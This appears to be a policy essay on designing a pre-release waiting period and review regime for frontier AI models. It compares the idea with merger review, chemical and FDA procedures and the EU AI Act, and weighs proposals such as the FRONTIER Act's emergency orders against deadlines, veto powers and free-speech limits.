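The harder objection concerns the 10% and 50% shares. Merger review saves staff time because most mergers are harmless and an experienced lawyer can often tell this from the filing. For example, two companies that sell different things in different places are unlikely to reduce competition by merging. A developer has to file only when its model is among the most capable in existence, and nothing on the form is as reassuring as a lack of overlap between two merging companies.

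Merger statistics give a rough idea of how much the rate of in-depth review depends on deal size. In fiscal 2025 companies reported 195 deals worth between $200 million and $300 million. The agencies investigated seven and issued no second requests. Of the 19 reported deals above $10 billion, they investigated ten and issued second requests in four, or 21%, which is ten times the overall rate. If frontier models resemble the largest deals, an office that receives 30 filings a year might examine about six in depth, and two or three teams could handle those.

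But the comparison probably makes AI review look easier than it would be. Merger staff can check a company's claims by calling its customers and competitors. Before release, a model has few or no outside users, and the main evidence about its abilities comes from the developer's own tests. Those tests can miss an ability that appears only after someone has spent weeks building the right tools around the model, which is the work second-stage review exists to do. In those cases, screening on paper would fail to flag the models that most need second-stage review.

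A cautious office would respond by sending nearly every new model to second-stage review. The first 30 days would become a formality, and every developer would face a wait of ten weeks or more. Splitting the review into two stages would no longer reduce the number of staff needed.

The strength of this objection depends on what counts as a filing. It is largely right for new flagship models, and the office should expect to test almost all of them. It is much weaker for the smaller models and updates that make up the rest of a developer's releases. If ten of the 30 filings were new flagships and the other 20 were variations on models the office had already tested, it could plausibly test about 40% of the filings, which would still require about four teams.

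### Making the work smaller

Brookings estimates that California's frontier AI law covers five to eight companies, which suggests that the regulator would receive filings from the same companies several times a year. Most merging companies are unfamiliar to the staff who read their forms, but an AI office could assign two or three people to each developer. They would know its earlier models, its security and how reliable its test results usually are, so a repeat filing could describe only what had changed. Staff might grow too trusting of a company they deal with every week, so the office would have to rotate them.

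Evaluators can also begin testing before the filing. If they build their tools on an unfinished version of the model, they might need only two or three weeks with the final one. Halving the length of each evaluation reduces the work as much as halving the number of models.

Outside evaluators could take on more of the routine tests. Even in its larger budget, IFP assigns few staff to general capability testing because it says industry already does this well. It expects other departments, such as Energy and Homeland Security, to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers could submit an accredited evaluator's report with the first filing. Government staff would then check the report, repeat a sample of the tests and run the classified tests themselves.

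Outside reports would reduce the office's staffing needs by less than they reduce its evaluations. If they cut the share of models in second-stage review from 50% to 25%, the number of evaluations would halve, but the number of teams needed would fall only from four to three, because a small office needs spare capacity for busy months. Outside evaluators would also compete with the government for scarce specialists, few of whom have security clearances.

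An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. The office could instead assign evaluators and bill the developer. This would remove much of that incentive, but the office would have to keep a list of competent firms and check their work. A handful of developers may not provide enough business to support many such firms.

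## What should happen if the deadline passes before the review is done?

Suppose a developer files on 1 March under a 30-day rule, and on 31 March the government's testers need three more weeks. The statute must specify whether the developer may launch its service in the meantime. Existing laws and bills handle this in four different ways.

| Default outcome | Example | On 31 March | If the tests find a danger on 21 April |
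|---|---|---|---|
| The act may go ahead, but the authority can still challenge it | HSR Act | The service opens | The government can go to court while customers use the model |
| Silence counts as clearance | EU merger control | The service opens | The government has lost its chance to object under this law |
| No answer means no release | Licensing | The service stays closed | The service has never opened |
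| One extension, for a limited time | The House bill's extra 30 days | The service stays closed until 30 April at the latest | The authority still has nine days to act |

Under both American and European merger law, the companies may close if the deadline passes before the review is done. The HSR Act leaves the agencies free to sue later. The EU Merger Regulation instead treats the merger as approved if the European Commission has neither cleared it nor opened an in-depth investigation by the end of the first review, which lasts 25 working days in an ordinary case. The Commission would lose its case by missing a deadline, so it almost never misses one. But companies usually discuss a draft filing with its staff for weeks or months before they file formally, so much of the waiting happens before the review period begins.

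An extension is only half an answer, since the statute still needs a default outcome for the second deadline. The House bill chooses release.

### The FTC's warning letters

In August 2021, the FTC began sending warning letters to try to make the first default outcome more useful. It used these form letters to tell companies that its investigation remained open, that it might later find their deal unlawful, and that they would be closing it at their own risk.

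The letters gave the FTC no new power, but they made the risk of a later suit harder to ignore. The FTC could send a letter without identifying anything wrong with the deal. A company that received one could still close on schedule, but it had less assurance that the matter was over.

The practice seems to have faded since the early Biden administration. Companies have little reason to take the warning seriously because the agencies rarely sue after the waiting period ends.

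An AI office could send similar letters when it ran out of time. Large customers might then wait until the tests were done before building products on the model. A letter would not affect weights the developer had already published.

### OpenAI's answer

Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, compulsory evaluation by CAISI would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would test the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer could release the model regardless, but would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

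Under OpenAI's blueprint, a statute would set the time allowed for the review, though OpenAI doesn't suggest a number of days. If CAISI failed to finish because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint doesn't discuss delays that the developer causes, for instance by giving the testers slow access. "Other constraints" could be read loosely to cover those delays, so a statute would need to exclude them.

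Another part of the blueprint would reduce the effect of a missed deadline. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems on government devices unless the systems had gone through a recognized safety evaluation. If a developer released a model untested because CAISI was late, it might lose government customers until someone finished the evaluation. That gives the developer a reason to keep cooperating, although the incentive would be weaker for one that sells mainly to the public.

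Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that under this rule, the more overloaded CAISI is, the more models are released without a finished evaluation. She says this inverts the usual precautionary logic, because a regulator that is too busy ends up permitting the release. She would either match CAISI's funding to its workload or replace automatic release with a time-limited extension.

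OpenAI's condition that CAISI must first have the capacity partly addresses this problem. It doesn't help if three developers file within days of each other, or if CAISI's budget is cut five years later. Automatic release also gives developers bad incentives. A company that expects a difficult evaluation would benefit from filing when the testers are busiest, and it would have little reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI.

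### The case for a firm deadline

Khan herself grants one argument for OpenAI's design, that no single government censor controls whether a company can release its model. Without a firm deadline, officials can block a model by not answering, and never have to give a reason that a court could examine. The government also decides how many testers to hire. If it hires too few to finish in time, it seems fairer to let the release go ahead without a completed review than to block the developer's launch.

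Delay can also hurt the people the review should protect. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that testing needs consistent and repeatable procedures so that hospitals, utilities and others defending their systems get new models soon enough to stay ahead of attackers. OpenAI gains from predictable launch dates, but the point about defenders still holds if the new model is much better at finding weaknesses and they cannot get it during the waiting period.

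Neither side of this argument has evidence from AI, because no compulsory waiting period for models has expired yet. Chemical regulation offers some evidence, because Congress changed the default outcome partway through a long-running programme.

### What happened when silence stopped meaning yes

Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, and could start after 90 days unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a formal finding on about 20% of filings. It dropped the other 80% from review and let those chemicals go to market.

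The Lautenberg Act reversed this in June 2016. It kept the 90-day deadline, but EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before the company may start production. This changed the law from a notify-and-wait rule to something close to licensing.

EPA's older statistics don't give review times, so an exact before-and-after comparison isn't possible. But far fewer companies could start on day 91 under the new law: very few, compared with most under the old one. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the times for completed reviews. The last column covers new microorganisms, which fall under the same law and deadline.

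| Year EPA finished the review | Chemicals: within 90 days | Chemicals: more than 180 days | Microorganisms: within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 53% | 93% |
| 2018 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8% | 70% | 92% |
| 2021 | 6% | 71% | 97% |
| 2022 (to 16 May) | 0% | 90% | 65% |

Some chemicals waited much longer. In May 2022, EPA was still reviewing 10% of the notices it had received in 2018.

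The queue shrank at first and then grew. The amendment restarted the review of 337 pending notices, according to the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Pace and outcomes of EPA new chemical reviews* reports that the backlog fell from 300 to below 150 in the first half of 2017, and EPA promised to clear it by July. But the queue was 204 in January 2021 and 361 in June 2023, by the industry's figures. EPA had 427 notices open on 1 April 2025, although 136 of those were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

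By 28 May 2026 the total was 453, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day mark and 307 had waited more than a year. Elsewhere the same page gives 409 of 446. These counts don't all include the same kinds of notice, so the trend is more reliable than the exact differences.

### How much of the delay came from the new default?

EPA says that the amendment increased its workload about fivefold, because it went from making findings on 20% of filings to making them on all of them. The number of findings rose much less than that by fiscal 2024, because companies were filing fewer notices. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* shows 589 ordinary chemical notices in fiscal 2015, and by fiscal 2024 the number had fallen to 167. With microorganisms and significant new uses included, the fiscal 2015 total was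 628 notices, and 20% of those is about 125 findings. In fiscal 2024 EPA received 192 notices, each of which needed a finding. On that count the work rose by about half, although findings probably also became harder to make, and the rise was far steeper in the first years.

The chemical industry blames the fall in filings on uncertainty about review times. If that is right, the delays kept some chemicals from reaching EPA. Other causes may have contributed, since manufacturers had filed fewer notices in some earlier years too.

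Several other things changed along with the default outcome. Congress now required EPA to restrict any chemical it lacked enough information to judge. The same amendment set deadlines for reviewing chemicals already on the market, and those reviews needed the same experts. EPA's budget requests for the programme stayed roughly level until fiscal 2023. A reorganization in 2020 moved about 15% of the new-chemicals staff to other work, and by June 2022 the division had two human health assessors. EPA also had to redo many assessments because companies sent information late.

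GAO partly blamed poor workforce planning. EPA replied that GAO had overstated this and that the main cause was a lack of money. Each explanation suits the agency offering it, and both are probably partly right.

EPA's record on microorganisms suggests that requiring a finding doesn't have to make reviews slow. EPA completed between 13 and 40 microorganism reviews in each full year, mostly on time. But it uses a different process for them, and of the 133 it completed from 2017 to May 2022, it cleared all but one without restrictions. An AI office would have about as few cases, but they would be as difficult as the chemical reviews.

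### What the new default bought, and what it cost

The change led EPA to restrict a larger share of new chemicals. In fiscal 2015 it received 589 notices and issued 48 consent orders, which let a company sell a chemical under conditions. Since the amendment it has allowed 1,001 notices with restrictions, 56% of those on which it made a finding. It has almost never refused a notice outright, and companies have withdrawn another 466. Some of the rise follows directly from the new standard, and EPA had also restricted chemicals through separate rules before 2016. The figures don't measure how many of the new restrictions prevented an injury.

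Much of the harm from late reviews fell on companies. GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers for *New Chemicals Program* (2025), and 16 reported delays. Eleven described damage to customer relations, ten described financial effects, and six said the process favoured existing chemicals over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and GAO didn't check every claim.

The last complaint also matters for safety. A senior EPA official agreed at a 2022 Senate hearing that companies sometimes design new chemicals to replace older, riskier ones, so a slow review can keep the riskier product in use. Delay could likewise keep an older AI model in use when its replacement is harder to misuse.

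A hard deadline may also lead staff to rush. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* reports that complaints inside EPA accused the agency of putting the 90-day deadline ahead of safety. The complaints led EPA's inspector general to investigate. The resulting report described inconsistent reviews and a shortage of resources, but those findings don't establish that the allegation was true. An environmental group told GAO that the programme shouldn't be judged by speed at all, because its purpose is to evaluate chemicals thoroughly before they enter the market.

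### The extension nobody used

The chemical law already allows something like the time-limited extension that Khan suggests. EPA may add up to 90 days in total for good cause, but it must publish its reasons, which the company can challenge in court. Yet EPA told GAO that between 2016 and the audit it had used this power only once, because of the government shutdown that ended in early 2019.

EPA relied on consent instead. Its regulations let a company voluntarily suspend the clock on its own notice, and EPA obtained a suspension in almost every late case. EPA therefore told GAO that it didn't consider itself to have missed the deadlines. When it looked for late reviews without a suspension, it found 22 in six years, probably due to data entry errors, and 20 of those were off by a week or less.

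When a company refuses to suspend the clock, EPA must decide using the information the agency has. If that information is insufficient, the law requires EPA to impose restrictions, which may include more testing before any sales. Most companies evidently prefer to wait. Merging companies sign timing agreements for similar reasons.

Companies also suspended the review clock under the old law. EPA (2016) reported that when the amendment took effect, they had already done so for chemicals that worried the agency, while the two sides negotiated orders. Only about 115 valid notices were still within an active 90-day period. So the old default let harmless chemicals through quickly, but doubtful ones could wait well beyond the deadline under either law.

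In early 2026, House and Senate committees each published a draft bill that would limit suspensions, as Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) reports. The House draft would also require the head of EPA to personally explain each missed deadline in writing, according to Hill Heat (2026). Democrats objected to both drafts on several grounds. In June, the National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the backlog had shrunk slightly but that EPA was still falling further behind its deadlines.

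### When an extension is worth its cost

In principle, the choice between releasing on time and extending the wait comes down to one comparison. The authority should extend if

chance that the extra review prevents a harm × size of the harm > cost of the delay

Suppose that extending the review by a month costs $30 million and the harm it might prevent would cost $50 billion. If the extra month has a 0.1% chance of preventing that harm, the expected loss from skipping it is $50 million, so the extension is worth it. At 0.01%, the expected loss is $5 million and the extension isn't worth it. The break-even chance is 0.06%, or about one in 1,700.

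The chance that extra review time prevents harm is smaller than the chance that the model is dangerous. For the extra time to help, the model must have a serious flaw, the testers must find it in that time, and their finding must lead somebody to prevent the harm. If the chances of these steps, each given the ones before it, are 1%, 50% and 20%, the chance that the extra time prevents harm is 0.1%. The third step depends heavily on whether the authority can stop a release or only advise against it.

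Nobody knows any of these numbers well. There is no record of past AI disasters from which to calculate a rate, and the tests are too new to know how often they miss a dangerous ability. The size of the harm is just as uncertain, so the next table varies both inputs.

| Chance that the extra review prevents the harm | $1 billion harm | $50 billion harm | $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $500 million | $10 billion |
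| 0.1% | $1 million | $50 million | $1 billion |
| 0.01% | $0.1 million | $5 million | $100 million |

The expected loss exceeds $30 million in five of the nine cells. Reasonable people could defend the assumptions behind most of these cells, so the formula can't settle the argument between Khan and OpenAI. The $30 million figure is also uncertain, because some of a developer's lost sales go to rivals and the harm to defenders who go without the model is hard to estimate in dollars.

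The formula does expose a problem with incentives. Testers who have worked for four weeks and found nothing have already ruled out the flaws that are easier to find, so they would gain less from another month than testers who haven't started. When applied to one model at a time, the formula therefore rewards an office for being late, which is a good reason to cap the extension however dangerous the models may be.

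### A different default for published weights

The comparison also changes if the developer can withdraw the model. In the $50 million case, suppose the harm is equally likely on any day of the first year. If a hosted service opens on time and the developer withdraws the model when the testers finish 30 days later, the public faces 30 days of risk instead of 365. The expected loss from not extending falls to about $4 million, far less than the cost of the delay. Even if half the year's risk fell in the first month, the expected loss would be $25 million.

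With published weights the loss stays at $50 million, because a finding on day 60 comes too late to recall the copies. On these figures, it is better to extend the wait for weights but let a hosted service open while testing continues, provided someone can get the service withdrawn after a bad result. If a model shows clear warning signs, extending the wait makes sense even for a hosted service, because at a 1% chance, 30 days of exposure would cost about $41 million.

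A statute could follow this pattern by automatically extending the wait once if a developer plans to publish a model's weights and the tests are unfinished. For a hosted service, the office would have to name a specific concern to extend the wait. Either extension might last 30 days, after which the developer could release the model unless the office had acted.

The law would also have to limit the pauses a developer can agree to, or a single extension could turn into several. Staff could ask a developer to pause its review period, and it would probably agree, as chemical companies do. The law could count any pause the office requests toward the 30 days and require the head of the office to publish the reason for each one.

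## Does the regulator need the power to stop a release?

Merging companies take the waiting period seriously because a federal judge can stop a deal that may substantially lessen competition. Without that legal standard and a judge to enforce it, the companies could wait 30 days and close the deal regardless of what the agency's staff found. A legislature that writes a waiting period for AI models has to decide what would make a model too dangerous to release and who, if anyone, could stop its release.

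### Is there a test a judge could apply?

The merger test is vague too. The Clayton Act sets no numerical threshold for a substantial loss of competition, and judges have to predict what two companies will do after they combine. But judges can draw on more than a century of cases, and the economists on each side mostly use the same measures, such as market shares and past prices.

Definitions for frontier AI are much less established. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the House in July, defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. The harm counts only if the model helped with a weapon in a way that isn't publicly available, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

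Suppose testers find that untrained people using a new model complete 40% of a laboratory exercise related to making a pathogen, compared with 25% using web search. The model has clearly helped, but whether it creates a material risk of 50 deaths depends on how many people would try, whether they could finish the remaining steps, and how closely the exercise resembles the real work. There is no agreed method for estimating that risk from the test score, so competent experts could testify on opposite sides and a judge would have little basis for choosing between them. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators, by contrast, have established measurements for harms such as liver damage.

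### The case for each kind of power

Some proposals, including OpenAI's blueprint and Warner's S. 5061, would give officials access to a model but no power to stop its release. The best argument for this approach is that there is no agreed test for when to block a release, so officials with a veto could block one on a hunch. Their advice could be useful even without such a test. A developer would also have less reason to hide a bad result from testers who can't block the launch. It would still have reason to heed their warnings, because after an accident it might have to explain to a jury why it ignored a written one.

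Supporters of an emergency power need only believe that officials could recognize some emergencies, such as attackers using a model to shut down hospital networks, even if officials can't judge every new model. The government would leave ordinary releases alone, and once a model is in use, officials could rely on evidence of what it has done instead of its test scores.

Others want a power to block any model that fails its tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026). He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to require testing and audits, and the release of any model that threatens public safety to be "blocked or reversed". A regulator might use an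 emergency power only after the damage has begun.

A veto can also improve the tests. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator usually sets a higher bar for release than the company would, so the company tests more. A company that depends on future products also wants to keep the regulator's trust, because a good reputation can shorten the next review. Frontier developers release several models a year, so this incentive would probably be strong for them.

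Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Those motives wouldn't make Amodei's argument wrong, but they are a good reason to check what the company proposed.

### What Anthropic's framework would allow

Anthropic (2026) is more cautious in the framework it published in June alongside the essay. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, but only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research and development spending exceeds $1 billion. On how to block dangerous models, Anthropic lists options and acknowledges "much room for debate".

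An agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards running.

Only the last violation involves a judgment about danger, and even there the agency relies on a conclusion that the developer or evaluator has already reached. A judge can decide whether an evaluator had enough time much more easily than whether a model might help someone kill 50 people. This approach partly gets around the lack of an agreed test, but it gives the evaluators a lot of power. One of the optional safeguards would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, even if the NSA's classified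 tests revealed a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed.

The remedies are also weaker than the essay suggests. The agency could seek fines for deploying a model with inadequate safeguards, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. None of these would delay a new model while outsiders test it. The developer publishes its system card when it deploys the model, and the evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which could be almost six months old. A developer with no past violations could publish a dangerous model's weights before any outsider had examined them, and the ban would apply only to its next model.

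Anthropic lists court enforcement as another optional safeguard. The agency would have to sue, as in merger law. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency might impose a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic chose court enforcement in its later draft bill.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use without going to court, after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could be narrow, for instance cutting off certain customers or allowing a use only with a particular safeguard.

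The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean a risk, not an event. Read literally, a model could meet the definition as soon as it posed a material risk, even if any attack were years away. A court might read the definition more narrowly because the section's title refers to emergency orders. Congress should clarify the definition, because the literal reading would turn an emergency power into a general power to stop dangerous models.

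The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the risk is too urgent. The developer can then ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must share the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it, a phrase the bill doesn't define. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct the hearing, but the Secretary makes the final decision on the order.

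Suppose the developer and the Secretary both use all the time the bill allows them for the hearing.

| Day | What happens | Can a court review the order? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order | Only on certain constitutional claims |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing | Only on certain constitutional claims |
| 40 | The Secretary upholds the order and issues a final one | Yes |
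| 130 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | Yes |

The provisional order lapses on day 45 unless the Secretary issues a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the reasons. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The finding must include an assessment that applies any relevant testing methods the Commerce Department has published. If there are none, the Secretary can skip the assessment, which gives the department a small incentive not to publish any.

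The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may set the order aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. The judge therefore reviews whether the Secretary's reasoning is sound and does not decide whether the model is dangerous. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. In merger law, the agency has to bring the case instead of the company.

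A provisional order gets even less scrutiny. If the Secretary let one lapse on day 45, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the evidence had justified it. The Secretary could not issue another order on the same facts, but 45 days is longer than the initial waiting period for a merger. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

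The bill has no waiting period, so the Secretary may not hear of a danger in time. Developers can wait until the day of release to publish their transparency reports. Licensed evaluators must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must have a licensed evaluator. A waiting period would give the Secretary earlier warning about other developers.

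### How the FDA stops a drug trial

The FDA already has a notify-and-wait rule that includes the power to stop a trial. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people files an application and may begin 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which doesn't require a judge's approval. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a division director can order a hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing.

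The FDA can put a first-stage trial on hold for reasons that include an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", unqualified investigators and a misleading brochure. It can also do so if the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks, so it doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous. An AI office with the same power could hold a model because the developer had tested it too little, without having to predict a catastrophe.

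A clinical hold also reverses the default outcome. The FDA is supposed to answer the company's complete response to the hold within 30 days, but even if it misses that deadline, the company may not proceed until the FDA tells it the hold is over. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, and the notify-and-wait rule then works like a licensing rule for that trial.

Commenters objected to this informality when the FDA wrote the procedure in 1987. One asked for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and a right to speak to the official first. Another proposed that no hold take effect until the company had used up its appeals, unless people's safety or rights were at stake. The agency refused in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, explaining that its reviewers have little time to decide. It did limit its review of first-stage trials to the participants' safety, to avoid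 obstructing early research. An AI office would also be short of time, since it could hardly test a model and prepare a lawsuit in the same 30 days.

The FDA uses holds often. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that the agency put 26% of applications to test biological products on hold in fiscal 2021. The share has since fallen, and RAPS reports that early meetings with companies, new procedures and staff training helped to reduce the number of holds. Merger agencies, by comparison, issue second requests in about 2% of eligible deals. Drug trials and mergers are very different, but officials are also likely to use a power more when it takes only a telephone call.

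A drug trial usually exposes a limited number of people under medical supervision, and the company still needs FDA approval before it can sell the drug. A first trial is therefore more like giving a model to a few trusted partners than launching it publicly. A statute that copied the clinical hold for public releases would give officials a quick, informal power over something much more like selling a drug than testing one.

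### What the European Commission can do

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given it serious and well-supported grounds for concern. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

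The Commission may first hold a dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. This resembles a merger settlement. But the Act requires no waiting period before release, so the Commission will often deal with a model that is already on sale.

| Power | What officials must show | Who orders the stop | How the company can contest it |
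|---|---|---|---|
| Merger injunction | The deal may substantially lessen competition | A federal judge | It defends itself in court before the order |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | A preliminary case that catastrophic risk is imminent | The Secretary of Commerce | A hearing before the Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | A lawsuit afterwards |
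| FDA clinical hold | Significant risk, or too little information, among other grounds | An FDA division director | A request for reconsideration by the FDA |
| EU AI Act | A breach of duties or a systemic risk | The Commission | A challenge in the EU courts |

### What a wait can do without a power to stop

A warning is sometimes enough. Suppose the NSA finds that a new model can break into a widely used hospital records system. In 30 days, the software's maker could probably write a patch, and many hospitals could install it. The AI developer could then release the model on schedule with much less risk to those hospitals. Blocking the release alone would protect them only until a rival's model had the same ability, while the patch would work against both models.

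Biological threats are harder to prepare for than hacking. Anthropic's framework points out that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, a month's warning would do little for the public, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model. The 2026 executive order covers only hacking, so it can do a fair amount of good without a power to stop releases. Warner's bill also covers dangers to public health, against which advice alone is much less effective.

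The form of release also matters. A company can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did within hours in the Fable 5 shutdown. A later suspension can't undo what customers have already done with the model, but it can prevent further use.

A suspension does much less once a developer has published the weights. A FRONTIER Act order would cover modified versions of the model and would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them. But it would not bind a stranger running downloaded weights. An emergency power over weights is therefore useful mainly if officials learn of the danger before publication, which is the strongest reason to pair that power with a waiting period.

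### Could officials misuse the power?

A government that can stop releases could use that power to punish a company it disliked or to help that company's rivals. When Anthropic published its framework on 10 June, it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply chain risk, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted. The order that led to the Fable 5 shutdown came two days later. These events don't prove a political motive, but a company that needs an official's goodwill before every launch will hesitate to criticize that official, even if the official never stops a model.

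Officials stopped Fable 5 without an AI statute. If Congress doesn't give the regulator the power to stop a release, officials may keep improvising with other laws that give developers fewer safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this limit applies only to restrictions based on that kind of risk, so an official who cited a lesser national security concern might avoid it. The Commerce Department never disclosed its concern about Fable 5, so it is hard to know whether the limit would have applied in that case. A stronger version would cover any federal order that restricts a release because of the model's capabilities.

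Anthropic's framework suggests holding all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standard. A judge could then compare test results, and an office that stopped one model but allowed a rival with similar results would have to explain why. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule, although it would require the Secretary to publish final orders and to send every order to Congress within three days.

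Officials could also show favoritism by doing nothing. The bill allows the Secretary to act on a warning but does not require it, so a Secretary who was close to a developer could leave a dangerous model on the market. Court review of orders would not address this, because there would be no order to review.

### The free-speech objection

A developer could argue that the First Amendment protects its right to publish its model's weights. American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

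Courts have extended some of this protection to software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that encryption source code was speech and that the licensing rules for exporting it were an unlawful prior restraint, partly because they gave officials wide discretion and lacked a firm deadline and court review. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. A developer could argue that researchers likewise share ideas by publishing weights, and that a compulsory wait is itself a restraint even if the government cannot extend it.

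The government would reply that weights are billions of numbers that people download to run a model, and that nobody reads them as a message. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Selling access to a hosted model looks even more like ordinary commerce, though customers might claim a right to receive the model's output.

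The government could also cite a 1979 case in which a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. But the government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the danger justified the order. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech.

Courts would probably look closely at the procedure for stopping a release. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censors must act within a short fixed period, must go to court to keep a film off the screen, and must bear the burden of proof. Merger procedure comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. A telephone hold with no end date would be much harder to defend if an office applied it to model weights. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would be too, because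 a developer could wait up to 45 days for ordinary court review. The bill lets courts hear claims that the emergency section is unconstitutional, but it is unclear whether that includes a challenge to a particular order.

A statute could let the office act as quickly as the FDA but still require it to go before a judge, as the merger agencies must. The office might impose a hold on its own authority for, say, 14 days, and the hold would then lapse unless the government had gone to court. The judge would still have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. Until one exists, the statute could let the government bring its case on narrower grounds, such as a developer's refusal to give testers proper access or the developer's own results showing a serious danger.

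## What would waiting cost a new entrant?

Suppose a new company spends $20 million a month, is about to finish its first frontier model, and has nothing else to sell. Under a notify-and-wait rule, it would have to prepare a filing, delay its launch for the fixed period, risk a second-stage review, and let outsiders examine its secrets. The filing would probably cost the least. The second-stage review is the most dangerous, because a company with no income can run out of money before the review ends.

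### What it costs to file

The merger filing fee rises with the size of the deal, in six steps under the FTC's 2026 schedule.

| Value of the deal | Fee |
|---|---|
| Less than $189.6 million | $35,000 |
| $189.6 million to just under $586.9 million | $110,000 |
| $586.9 million to just under $1.174 billion | $275,000 |
| $1.174 billion to just under $2.347 billion | $440,000 |
| $2.347 billion to just under $5.869 billion | $875,000 |
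| $5.869 billion or more | $2.46 million |

The merger filing fee never exceeds about 0.06% of the deal's value. An AI office funded entirely by fees would have to charge more. Raising $84 million a year from thirty filings would require a fee of $2.8 million each, or about four days of the entrant's spending. A legislature could scale the fee to the developer's revenue, as the merger schedule scales it to deal value, so that a company with no sales would pay a token amount.

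The best estimate of the paperwork comes from the FTC's *Supplemental Supporting Statement for Amendments to the Hart-Scott-Rodino Rules* (2024), which put the old merger form at 37 hours and the 2025 form at 105. The FTC asked 15 government lawyers who had recently prepared filings in private practice how much time each change would add. Their answers averaged 68 extra hours, ranging from 10 for the simplest filings to 121 for a buyer that competed with its target or had supply links to it. At $583 an hour, the average filing would cost $39,644 more, or about $61,000 in all.

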